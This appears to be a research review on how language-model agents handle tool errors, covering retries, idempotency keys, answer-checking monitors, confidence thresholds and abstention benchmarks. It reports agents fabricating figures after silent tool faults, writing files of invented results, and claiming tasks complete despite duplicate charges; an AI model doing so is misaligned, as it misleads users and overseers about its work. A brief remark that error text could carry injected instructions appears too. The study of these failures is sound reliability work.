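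Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees it, without retrying or raising a problem, and bases its answer on that data. Agents that retried less fabricated more often, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that agents fabricate under pressure after repeated retries fail. On persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 21% of runs. Agents that retried three or more times fabricated in 7% and failed honestly in 82%.

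Retrying may have little to do with honesty, because the retry counts partly reflect how the tool failed. A call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so agents retried little in these runs, which also had the most fabrication. When a tool plainly refused access, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried.

A second experiment gives better evidence because only the tool's output varied, while the task, the tool and the timing of the fault stayed the same. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16% when it returned a refusal stating that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal, but the gap for the smallest Llama model was only four points.

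When a tool returned partial or malformed data that looked valid, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it would not have helped much, because the tool would have returned damaged data again. The agents needed to check the result another way.

In a separate experiment, Kraishan measured how often agents notice faults, using 24 tasks and six models (the reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3). Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error and 59% with a plausible wrong value. They did the same in 27% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values may have been false alarms.

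Silent failures also happen without any injection. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent queries to live commercial services. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error in either case. It also ignored a badly formatted limit on company size and returned the same 160,884 results as with no limit.

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer with such services. In 94 runs, the model ended up with an empty result, usually because it had used a reasonable word that the service did not recognise. The models tried another word in only 12% of these runs, and never found one that worked. In 41% they told the user that there were no matches, and in 12% they made up a figure. The tool's supplier could prevent this failure by listing the permitted values in the tool's machine-readable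 description. For the parameter that caused the trouble, this reduced silent failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second language model that supervises the agent. After an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can tell the agent to change course, for example if it keeps repeating a call that cannot succeed. When the agent is ready to answer, the monitor makes up to four checks:

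- **Grounding:** at least one of the main values in the answer must appear in a tool's output.
- **Restating:** if the answer contains no value to check, the agent must state its result again.
- **Recalculation:** if the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the monitor works it out again from the rows the agent retrieved.
- **Relevance:** the answer must address the question the user asked.

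Ordinary code performs the first three checks, and only the last needs a language model. An earlier version asked a model whether each answer was fabricated and rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. The newer monitor can still be wrong, but a rejection does less harm because the agent can revise its answer and resubmit it.

With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. All four agents fabricated less. The two Llama agents gained the most correct answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5's correct recovery rate fell by about six percentage points. Some of the gain may come from the monitor's advice during the task, because the monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. The monitor also added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps.

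The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. Mistakes like the false revenue total are hard for it to catch because no error appears during the task to trigger it. The total also passes the recalculation, since it matches the rows the agent retrieved, and it answers the right question. To catch such mistakes, the monitor would need information from outside the returned data, such as the expected number of rows.

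The recalculation check covers only simple totals, averages and counts, and it wrongly rejected some correct answers that needed a further step, such as converting a total into another unit.

### Do warnings and reasoning help?

A simpler remedy is to warn the agent in its prompt. The warning in ToolMaze helped considerably, even with silent faults. But when Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication fell only from 17% to 14% overall, and it did not fall for partial data. Kraishan told the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was as expected, but they detected no more faults than before.

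The type of fault may explain the difference. An agent that looks for errors can see that a price of −$50 is wrong. But Kraishan's silent faults changed a number by 20% to 60% or dropped one item from a list, so the result could still look normal. A warning can make an agent check the result more carefully, but it doesn't give the agent the missing data.

Advice can also make agents give up too soon. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a real installation of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. An agent that tried to finish early received either a neutral invitation to continue or a list of the unfinished steps with advice, including an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. With the advice, GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 66% to 57%. In the 20 cases where only the neutral message led to success, the agent given advice had met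 a rate limit of one or five seconds and reported failure without making another call. Some part of the message other than the instruction to report incomplete tasks could have caused this. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, also did worse with advice when the server returned a burst of errors.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps agents handle tool failures is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17% to 26%, while correct recovery stayed the same. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their next action more often. These results may not conflict, because Kraishan's ordinary models could still write out their thoughts. Kraishan also counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so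 a reasoning model that spotted a fault without mentioning it would have been counted as missing it.

### Why some tests find little damage

Rabanser and colleagues injected much milder faults. About 90% were explicit, such as timeouts and server errors, and their program chose at random whether to disturb each call, so no tool stayed broken. According to their published pseudocode, the program also made up to three attempts to recover from each fault before the agent saw it. These attempts had success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so only about 10% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have reached the agent. Since the program disturbed 20% of calls, the agent would have seen a fault in about 2% of them, and its next attempt would almost always have worked. By contrast, in ToolMaze and RetryRealistic, the fault affects a tool that the agent is using for the task, and a persistent fault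 stays on that tool.

Kraishan's results show that lasting faults make an agent's outcomes much less consistent than brief ones do. Even without faults, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. That rate dropped to 59% to 60% when a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value occurred once and then cleared, and to 40% when a tool disappeared permanently.

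Test results also depend on how success is measured. Kraishan compared the final state of the environment, and τ-bench, one of two benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used, compares the final state of a database. Neither comparison would detect the error if an agent left every record correct but gave the customer a wrong figure.

In Gupta's later experiments, two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model, completed every recoverable case for which the study has a result. The tasks mainly tested whether the models could carry out known steps, because the program around them already retried some failed calls and the prompt supplied the exact text to enter. Most of the faults were also explicit, so the results don't show whether these models would notice a less obvious one, such as output with half its rows missing.

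## After a tool error, how should an agent choose between retrying, changing course and stopping?

An agent should repeat a failed call only if the fault may clear on its own and a second call can do no harm. If the request was faulty, the agent should correct it. If neither repeating the call nor correcting it will help, the agent should look for another way to do the task, or stop and report the failure. An error message can show that a fault is temporary, but it rarely shows whether repeating the call is safe.

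### Four kinds of error

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors by the response they call for.

| Kind | Typical error | Response | In the flight task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Dropped connection, rate limit | Repeat the call, if repeating is safe | The seat search loses its connection |
| Fixable | A required value is missing | Correct the call | The departure date lies in the past |
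| Unrecoverable | Permission denied | Stop and tell the user | The airline's system bars the agent from changing group bookings |
| Ambiguous | Missing file | Investigate | No booking matches the customer's number |

An ambiguous error has no single right response. If no booking matches the number the customer gives, the customer may have mistyped it, or the airline may have already cancelled the booking. The agent can look up more information or ask the customer, since neither changes anything.

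An agent may still be able to finish a task after an unrecoverable tool call. If the airline has shut down one seat search but runs another, an agent that gives up after the first stops too early. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends a fallback, such as a substitute tool, for faults that persist, and handing over to a person for faults that nothing else can fix. A refused permission is a poor reason to look for a substitute, since the refusal may be deliberate.

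Ordinary code can sort many tool errors, but it needs more than the general status code. AWS's *Retry behavior* classifies a reply with status 400 as transient if its detailed error code is "RequestTimeout" and as not worth retrying if the code is "ValidationException".

### How many retries are worth making?

Each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is persistent. Suppose that 70% of faults are transient and that each retry of a transient fault works half the time. Out of 1,000 failed calls, 700 have transient faults, and the first retry fixes 350 calls, or 35% of the total. Of the 650 calls still failing, 350 have transient faults, and the second retry fixes 175, or 27% of the 650.

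| Failed retries so far | Calls still failing | Of these, transient | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 35% |
| 1 | 650 | 350 | 27% |
| 2 | 475 | 175 | 18% |
| 3 | 388 | 88 | 11% |

In general, after n failed retries the chance is (0.7 × 0.5ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.3).

A retry is worth making if its chance of success is greater than its cost divided by the value of success. If a working seat search is worth five times the cost of a retry, the threshold is 20%, and the agent should stop after two failed retries. If it is worth ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%, and the agent should stop after four, because the fifth retry has only a 6% chance of success. The chance falls with every failure, so once a retry is not worth making, no later one is either.

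The calculation assumes that persistent faults never clear, that the error message doesn't indicate the kind of fault, and that a retry's only downside is the time and computing it uses. It also assumes that retries succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue. If the airline's system is down for ten minutes, three retries within a second will all fail.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 70%. Iannillo and colleagues classed about 91% of the tool faults in their sample as persistent. At 91%, the first retry would work less than 5% of the time, and a limit of two retries would mostly waste calls. A harness that classifies the error first can retry a dropped connection several times and skip retries when permission is refused.

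### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

Retries can prolong an outage by adding traffic to a service that is already struggling. AWS's client libraries, which programs use to call its cloud services, limit this traffic in two ways: they wait between attempts and they cap the total number of retries. Under rules that programmers currently have to switch on, a library handles a failed request in four steps:

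1. It classifies the error as transient, as throttling (the service is turning requests away because it has too many) or as not retryable. It returns an error that is not retryable to the program at once.
2. If it has already made three attempts, it gives up.
3. It checks its retry budget and gives up if the budget is spent.
4. It waits, then sends the request again.

The wait before each retry is a random time between zero and a maximum. Before the first retry, the maximum is 50 milliseconds for a transient error and one second for throttling. It then doubles with each retry, up to 20 seconds, so a throttled request waits up to two seconds before its second retry. This doubling is called exponential backoff. The randomness, called jitter, prevents programs that failed together from all retrying at the same moment.

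For transient errors, the two waits total only 75 milliseconds on average. That is long enough for a brief network fault to clear, but not for a service that needs a minute to restart. An agent looking for a seat could reasonably wait longer.

The retry budget starts with 500 credits. Each retry uses 14 credits after a transient error or 5 after throttling, and the library returns those credits if the retry succeeds. A request that succeeds the first time adds one credit. A request whose two retries both fail after transient errors uses 28 credits, so about 18 of these in a row use up the budget. The library then reports failures without retrying until enough requests succeed.

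Agents need a retry limit that covers every layer. If the client library, the harness and the model each make three attempts, a single seat search can send 27 requests. AWS recommends capping retries within each agent run and keeping a shared count across all runs, since many agents can overload a service even if each stays within its own limit.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service altogether. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives example settings:

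1. While the service is healthy, calls go through and the breaker counts failures.
2. If half the calls within 60 seconds fail, or five in a row time out, the breaker opens.
3. While it is open, it rejects calls immediately, so agents can switch to a substitute without waiting.
4. Every 30 seconds it tests whether the service has recovered, and normal calls resume once it has.

All the agents share the breaker's state, so an agent can learn that a service is down before calling it. In the flight task, the agent should check the breakers for the booking and payment services before it cancels the old ticket. If the payment breaker is open, the agent should leave the customer on the morning flight for now.

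### Why a timeout does not show that a payment failed

A timeout means only that the harness stopped waiting. When the $40 charge in the flight task times out, how many times the customer is charged depends on whether the first request goes through and what the agent does next.

| The agent's next move | First request never executed | Executed, but the reply was lost | Still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
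| Sends a new charge (blind retry) | 1 charge | 2 charges | 2 charges |
| Repeats the charge with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks the list of charges and resends if it finds none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Does nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to a request. The payment service stores the key with the outcome, and if the same key arrives again, the service returns the original outcome instead of charging again. The agent can therefore resend the request without knowing whether the first one succeeded.

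The status check works in the middle column only if the list of charges is up to date, and it fails in the last column because the list is still empty. *OpenAgenet (2026)*, a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents, uses a more precise check. If a call that changes something times out, the agent looks up the status of the original request by its identifier. This helps most if the service can report that the request is still in progress.

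Li measured how often agents duplicate actions in six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs, and compared each run with a record of every change the services had made. In one experiment, a layer beneath the model automatically resent calls up to three times after timeouts and server errors. Among runs with faults, the share in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% across four models. Whenever a reply was lost, the layer duplicated the action before the model could check.

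Without that layer, the six strongest models checked before resending and duplicated only 0.5% of actions whose replies had been lost in a timeout. But when the first request was still on its way, they produced duplicates in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs with duplicates, so they would usually not have told a customer who had paid twice.

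Li also proved that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose an agent will resend the charge after five minutes if it still finds no payment. It has to resend at some point, or the customer would never get a ticket if the first request was lost. But if the first request takes six minutes to go through, the agent finds no payment at five minutes, resends, and charges the customer twice. Any other waiting time fails in the same way if the request can take longer than that.

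Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly-once success in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour led to exactly-once success in only 84%.

Keys prevented more duplicates than a long wait did, and without the delay. When Li changed the services so that every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of runs with faults, and duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 retries that reused a late request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key when retrying, for instance by adding "-retry1".

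*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures (2026)* describes computing the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and content, and the time interval in which it occurs. A retry in the next interval would get a new key, and so would a retry by a second agent that takes over the task. It is safer for the harness to create one key for each intended purchase, save it before the first attempt and reuse it until the outcome is known.

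Many services don't accept keys. With these services, the agent can check whether the action went through, wait out any guaranteed maximum delay, and then hand the case to a person. Li's agents were more cautious when they had no way to check. They passed 87% of these cases to a simulated human operator and duplicated 13% of the actions, compared with about 30% duplicated when they could check but had no key. The operator could see what had really happened, but airline staff might not be able to find out as quickly.

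### Presenting the same error in different ways

Agents don't always respond correctly to a clear error message. When Woo and colleagues left a transient error in the tool's reply, where agents normally find it, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then tested whether the error's position in the conversation affects what the model does next, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

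They paired each error with a sentence of guidance for its kind. For a transient error, it included the words "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." They compared three main ways of delivering the guidance:

- adding it to the end of the tool's reply;
- deleting the failed call from the history and adding a note, with the error and the guidance, to the user's earlier message;
- keeping the failed call and putting the same note in a new user message after it.

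Deleting the failed call from the conversation helped most models recover, but it prevented the Llama models from giving up when they should. Llama 3.3 70B stopped after an unrecoverable error in 95% of cases with the original conversation, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept and a new message added. A smaller Llama model stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the message was strengthened to say "Do not call any tool again".

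The researchers built the version with the new message into the program that runs the model, so the program now had to detect and classify errors itself. On ToolMaze, the benchmark of simulated tool faults, success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient faults, where Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3% to 43%.

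Woo and colleagues' program produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's test with 24 tasks, where the changes were −1.1 and +0.5 points. Loud/Quiet measures the final state of a long task, and Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change that state. Their program also gave no guidance when a tool was missing, because it classed that error as ambiguous.

Poor error classification also limited the gains on ToolMaze. The program gave the right guidance for only 30% of explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 4% and none for the rest. When the researchers supplied the exact kind of fault instead, success was another 17 to 19 points higher, even though they had moved the guidance back to the tool's reply, where it had worked less well in the earlier tests. Tool suppliers could provide much of this benefit by labelling their errors as temporary or permanent.

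The note also made a coding agent more honest in a small test. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note. Without it, one of the two models tested reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a file of invented results in 33%, while the other did each in 50%.

These experiments did not measure the harm from repeating a call that changes something. Telling an agent that a retry should succeed would be dangerous after a payment timeout, and Woo and colleagues recommend limiting that advice to calls that are safe to repeat. Copying an error into a user message may also lead the model to treat it as more authoritative, and an attacker could exploit this by putting instructions in the error text.

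### Adding a note to a suspect result

Guidance of this kind depends on an error message, which a silent failure doesn't produce. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses ordinary code to check each tool result for signs of a fault. The code learns simple rules from fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive, that a result repeats the city in the request, or that one date never comes before another. If a result breaks a rule, the code leaves the result unchanged but attaches a note naming the broken rule and tools that could help the agent recover. The agent can ignore the note.

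Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with silent faults. The agents completed 10.9% of the tasks without the notes and 28.1% with them. On τ-bench's shop tasks, completion rose by 14 points for one DeepSeek model and 12 for another.

The list of tools seems to account for the gain. When the researchers removed the list and kept the warning, agents did no better than without a note, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Describing the specific fault did not measurably improve on a general warning, although the test could have missed a difference smaller than about 18 points. After a note, agents switched to a listed substitute 49% of the time and retried the same tool 14% of the time.

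The notes can also mislead agents. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, the code raised 16 false alarms. The agents completed 74 tasks with or without the notes, but five tasks succeeded only with them and five only without them.

The code also misses faults that its rules don't cover. In tests with faults based on real incidents, the code detected about 46%, and agents completed no more tasks than before. It caught 83% of the faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 22% of those hidden in plausible text. In the flight task, it could flag a negative fare but would miss the $240 fare that the airline's own record lists as $310, because it checks each result separately and $240 is a normal price.

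### Which decisions belong in fixed code?

SHIELDA, the error-handling framework from Zhou and colleagues, puts most of these decisions in fixed code. It assigns each error to one of 36 types, then looks up what to do in a list of 48 responses.

| Type of error | Immediate response | What happens to the task | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | Retry with backoff | Continues | None |
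| Faulty tool output | Check the output's format | Aborts | None |
| Click on the wrong button | Hand over to a person | Skips the step | Compensate |
| Error spreading from an earlier step | Abandon the chain of steps | Aborts | Roll back |

SHIELDA uses a table to choose its response to an error, and the same classification always leads to the same response. Developers can inspect and test a table like this before an agent runs. If the response fails, SHIELDA passes the problem to a person, another agent or a backup program.

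Zhou and colleagues' error categories can be too broad for choosing a response. They group calls to the wrong tool, badly formed requests and timeouts together as failed tool calls, and the table gives them all the same first response. Retrying a badly formed request is useless, and retrying a payment after a timeout could charge the customer twice. The choice must also depend on whether the call changes anything and whether the service accepts a key for detecting repeated requests.

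Zhou and colleagues tested SHIELDA on a single case. They asked a coding agent to add a reviewer to a proposed change, but the agent tried to edit a protected file and GitHub rejected the edit. Tracing the rejection back to the agent's plan let the researchers instruct the agent not to touch such files, and it then produced a change that GitHub accepted. They did part of this process by hand. The new plan only mentioned the reviewer in text, with a placeholder username, so the agent met the technical constraint without getting anyone to review the change.

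The case for fixed code is strongest for idempotency keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a timeout, a valid key and clear rules for using it. Two versions reused the key in all 40 trials. The third, Luna, also did so when no other key was present. Luna used the right key in only 10 trials when the prompt included an irrelevant key labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 when the label was "Alternative key string". A payment should not depend on such a small difference in wording, and a harness can attach the saved key itself.

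Code is also better than a model at counting attempts, timing waits and enforcing circuit breakers. A model's input includes only its own conversation, which doesn't show that 200 other agents are calling the same failing service. AWS therefore puts retry limits and circuit breakers in the code that coordinates the agent's calls.

A model is better suited than code to decisions that depend on the meaning of the task. It can work out which date the customer intended, look into an ambiguous error, or judge whether a seat from a nearby airport would still be useful. Developers can't list every such situation in advance. Code can still limit the choice. For example, the notes in *Outcome Monitors* name the available tools and leave the model to pick one.

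When an agent can't check what happened, a stronger model won't make up for a tool that is unsafe to repeat. Li found that the choice of model accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in duplicates in such cases, while the tool's design, including whether it accepted keys, accounted for 81%. When a simple check could settle what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53%.

A safety layer can also make a model less careful. Li tested one in which the agent was told that the layer would check before any repeated call. GPT-6 Sol then referred only 3% of late payments and other delayed actions to the operator, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate in these cases rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer's check couldn't detect requests still on their way. The model should have been told only that the outcome was unknown. After the payment timeout in the flight task, the harness could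 repeat the charge with its saved key and, if the service still did not respond, report that the customer may or may not have paid. The model could then explain this to the customer and bring in airline staff without trying to buy another ticket.

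## When should falling confidence make an agent ask or stop?

A tool error is a definite signal that the harness can respond to, but often an agent only has reasons for doubt, such as two bookings that match the customer's name or a request that could refer to either of two flights. The agent should then ask or stop if its chance of being right is too low for the harm a mistake would do. No single level of confidence suits every action, because the agent can accept more doubt about holding a seat that it can release free of charge than about cancelling a ticket. Current agents are unreliable at estimating their chance of being right, and they often carry on after seeing clear evidence of a problem.

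### Where a confidence signal comes from

A confidence signal is a numerical estimate of the chance that an action or a whole task will turn out right. It can come from four sources.

| Source | How it works | In the flight task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own estimate | The model states how likely it is to succeed | The agent is 85% sure that it has the right booking |
| Token probabilities | The model gives each piece of text it writes a probability, and low ones suggest doubt | The model came close to writing a different booking number |
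| Disagreement between runs | The harness runs the task several times and compares the results | Two runs out of four choose another flight |
| An outside checker | Another model, or ordinary code, reviews the agent's work | A second model compares the booking with the customer's message |

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared self-assessment, token probabilities and repeated runs on five models and 478 customer-service and tool-use tasks. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence score than a failed one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation). They took the best method of each kind for each model and set of tasks, and the average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for comparing the actions taken in repeated runs. Even these modest figures overstate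 what a developer could expect, since a developer wouldn't know beforehand which method would do best.

No method worked in every setting. For one model on telephone-support tasks, averaging a token-probability score over the whole conversation gave an AUROC of 0.73. Using only the first turn gave 0.23, so failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones. On airline tasks, the AUROC for one form of self-assessment ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, depending on the model.

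The signals also differ in how much extra work they require. Token probabilities require none if the model's supplier reveals them, and self-assessment takes one more model call. Comparing runs took three more complete runs per task. For the airline's agent, that would mean three more cancellations and purchases, so comparing runs is only practical with simulated tools. Repeating just the agent's next decision avoids this problem, but it reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at best when Bouchard and Chauhan tried it with one model on airline tasks. They calculated all their main scores from finished runs, so the results don't show whether a signal would have come in time to prevent a harmful action.

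### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be calibrated, meaning its scores match the actual success rate, and still fail to distinguish right actions from wrong ones. The reverse is also possible.

Suppose 100 customers ask to change flights, and an agent working alone would get 80 of the changes right. The table compares three agents that ask a member of staff whenever their confidence is below 75%.

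| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for every change | Yes | 0.5 | Never asks; gets 20 changes wrong |
| B | 60% for the 80 it would get right, 50% for the other 20 | No | 1 | Asks about all 100 |
| C | 95% for 80 changes, of which 76 go right; 20% for 20 changes, of which 4 go right | Yes | 0.88 | Asks about 20; gets 4 wrong |

A test of calibration alone would rank A above B, although B's signal is more useful. The airline could see from its records that B's changes are always correct when it reports 60%. With a threshold of 55%, B would make no mistakes and ask only 20 questions. No threshold would help A, because A reports the same confidence for every change. The better calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found in recent models may therefore do little to help agents decide when to ask.

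### How confident is confident enough?

Suppose a right action is worth B, a wrong one costs L, and asking costs c but always produces the right answer. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, and asking has a value of B − c. The agent should act without asking if

pB − (1 − p)L ≥ B − c.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + L) ≥ B + L − c. Dividing by B + L gives the threshold:

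p ≥ 1 − c/(B + L).

An agent gains B if its action is right and loses L if it is wrong, so the difference between the two outcomes is B + L. The larger this difference is compared with c, the loss from asking a question, the surer the agent has to be to act without asking. For example, if B = 10 and c = 5, an agent that is 90% sure should act if L = 10 and ask if L = 200.

| | A mistake costs 10 | A mistake costs 200 |
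|---|---|---|
| Threshold for acting | 0.75 | 0.976 |
| Value of acting when 90% sure | 8 | −11 |
| Value of asking | 5 | 5 |

A fixed threshold of 0.75 for all actions would let the agent risk a serious mistake, while one of 0.976 would make it ask about minor actions even when asking does more harm than good. In the flight task, holding a seat for free might belong in the left column and cancelling the old ticket in the right.

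In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of 120 papers, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) trace thresholds of this kind to a 1970 rule by Chow for systems that may decline to classify an input. They point out that the usual way of evaluating such systems ignores what is lost when a system holds back halfway through a task.

That cost affects whether the agent should act or stop. Before the cancellation, stopping is worth about zero because the customer still has the morning ticket. If the agent has nobody to ask and a mistake costs 200, it should stop unless it is at least 95% sure (200 ÷ 210). After the cancellation, stopping leaves the customer stranded. If that costs 100 and there is still nobody to ask, the agent should act if it is at least about 48% sure.

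These figures apply only to doubts about facts, not to whether the agent is allowed to act. An agent that is 99% sure a customer would like a refund still needs permission to issue one.

### How small doubts add up

An agent's confidence can be above the threshold at every step while the task as a whole still has a good chance of going wrong. If a task has 20 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of going right, the chance that all of them go right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An agent that asks only when its confidence in a step falls below 97.6% would never ask, although nearly one task in five would contain a mistake.

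The calculation assumes that one wrong step makes the whole task fail, but agents can often correct a mistake. If this agent corrected half of its mistakes, its chance of success would rise to 90%. The calculation also gives every step equal weight, although a wrong search may waste only a few seconds while a wrong cancellation may lose a ticket.

The steps of a real task are also not independent, so multiplying their chances of success can give the wrong chance for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with a single coin toss. If two steps both succeed only when the coin lands heads, each has a 50% chance and multiplying gives 25%, but both succeed half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, multiplying still gives 25%, but they never both succeed. The airline's agent is closer to the first case. If it has the right booking, most of its later steps are likely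 to be right, and if it has the wrong one, they will all be wrong.

The agent therefore needs to estimate its chance of completing the whole task, based on everything that has happened so far. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do this. The model attempted each task several times and stated its chance of eventually succeeding with every action. It received a higher reward the closer this number was to the actual outcome.

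On simulated household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed no fewer tasks. Its ability to tell successes from failures improved less, with AUROC in the first three steps of a task rising by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the form of the reward. The agent mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail, and it could recognise these from the first step. It had more trouble telling good and bad attempts at the same task apart. An agent like this could decline a difficult booking at the start, but it would be worse at noticing that an ordinary one had gone wrong.

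These confidence estimates seem accurate partly because they reflect the length of the task, and longer runs are more likely to fail. When Hathidara tested the training method on recorded runs, a formula using only the step number and output length did at least as well as the model's trained confidence in two of three environments. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number alone. The models were also overconfident late in a task, but averaging over all the steps hid this.

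### Bayesian self-escalation

An agent that updates its estimate as it works also has to decide when to stop gathering evidence and ask. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes a rule called Bayesian self-escalation, in which a small model hands a task to a larger one partway through its answer:

1. The small model starts with its usual success rate, such as 60%.
2. After each token (a short piece of text), a program measures a sign of uncertainty, such as how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the possible next tokens.
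3. The program compares how common this sign was in past successes and past failures, and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule. If the sign was twice as common in failures, odds of 60 to 40 become 30 to 40, and the estimate falls to 43%.
4. If the estimate is below the threshold for that point, the larger model takes over and receives the partial work. Otherwise the small model continues.

At the last step, the threshold is q − γ/L, where q is the chance that the larger model is right, γ is the penalty for handing over, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer compared with a right one. This adapts the earlier formula to a helper that is sometimes wrong. Shaikh's simulation used q = 0.9, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, which gives a final threshold of 0.75.

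The earlier thresholds were far lower, between 0.02 and 0.08, because writing another token took little computing and provided more evidence. A simpler rule compared handing over at once with finishing alone, and ignored the value of waiting. It handed over 62% of tasks at the first token. It was less accurate than the full rule, at 93.4% compared with 96.0%, and used more computing.

Waiting for more evidence carries little risk in this simulation because generating another token changes nothing outside the model. An agent about to cancel a ticket can't wait in the same way, since its next step may cause the harm. It should apply the strict final threshold before every call it can't undo.

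The rule fails when the model is confidently wrong. When Shaikh gave 30% of failing tasks the same signs as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed more help.

Shaikh also tested a version with a constant threshold on 257 real programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% of them, and the larger model alone solved 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%, with the small model handing over 37% of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through its answer. The pair generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned many bad answers early. Letting it finish every answer before choosing which tasks to hand over took about 40% more tokens for the same accuracy. These counts don't adjust for the higher cost of the larger model's tokens. The larger model also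 failed on 44% of the tasks that the small one got wrong, so handing over a task often didn't get it solved.

### Do agents hold back when they should?

Liu and colleagues used their benchmark, AgentAbstain, to test what agents do when they have a good reason not to act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task changes one thing in the request, the tools or the data to give the agent a reason to abstain. An agent abstains by withholding the action and saying so, either by refusing or by asking.

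For tasks that involve a change, code checks whether the agent made the critical call, and a language model judges whether the agent refused or asked in its closing message. For tasks that only require information, the language model's judgment is the only check. The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

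Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models got 80.6% of tasks right when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain. Models that were good at one were not necessarily good at the other. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for abstaining, while Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

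The difficulty depended on the reason for abstaining.

| Reason to abstain | Example in the flight task | Average paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A tool is missing or has failed | The agent has no tool for buying tickets | 61% |
| The action could do great harm | The request would cancel every booking on a company's account | 46% |
| Information is missing, unclear or in conflict | Two sources give different fares | 40% |
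| The instructions contradict each other | The customer wants an evening flight that lands before noon | 33% |

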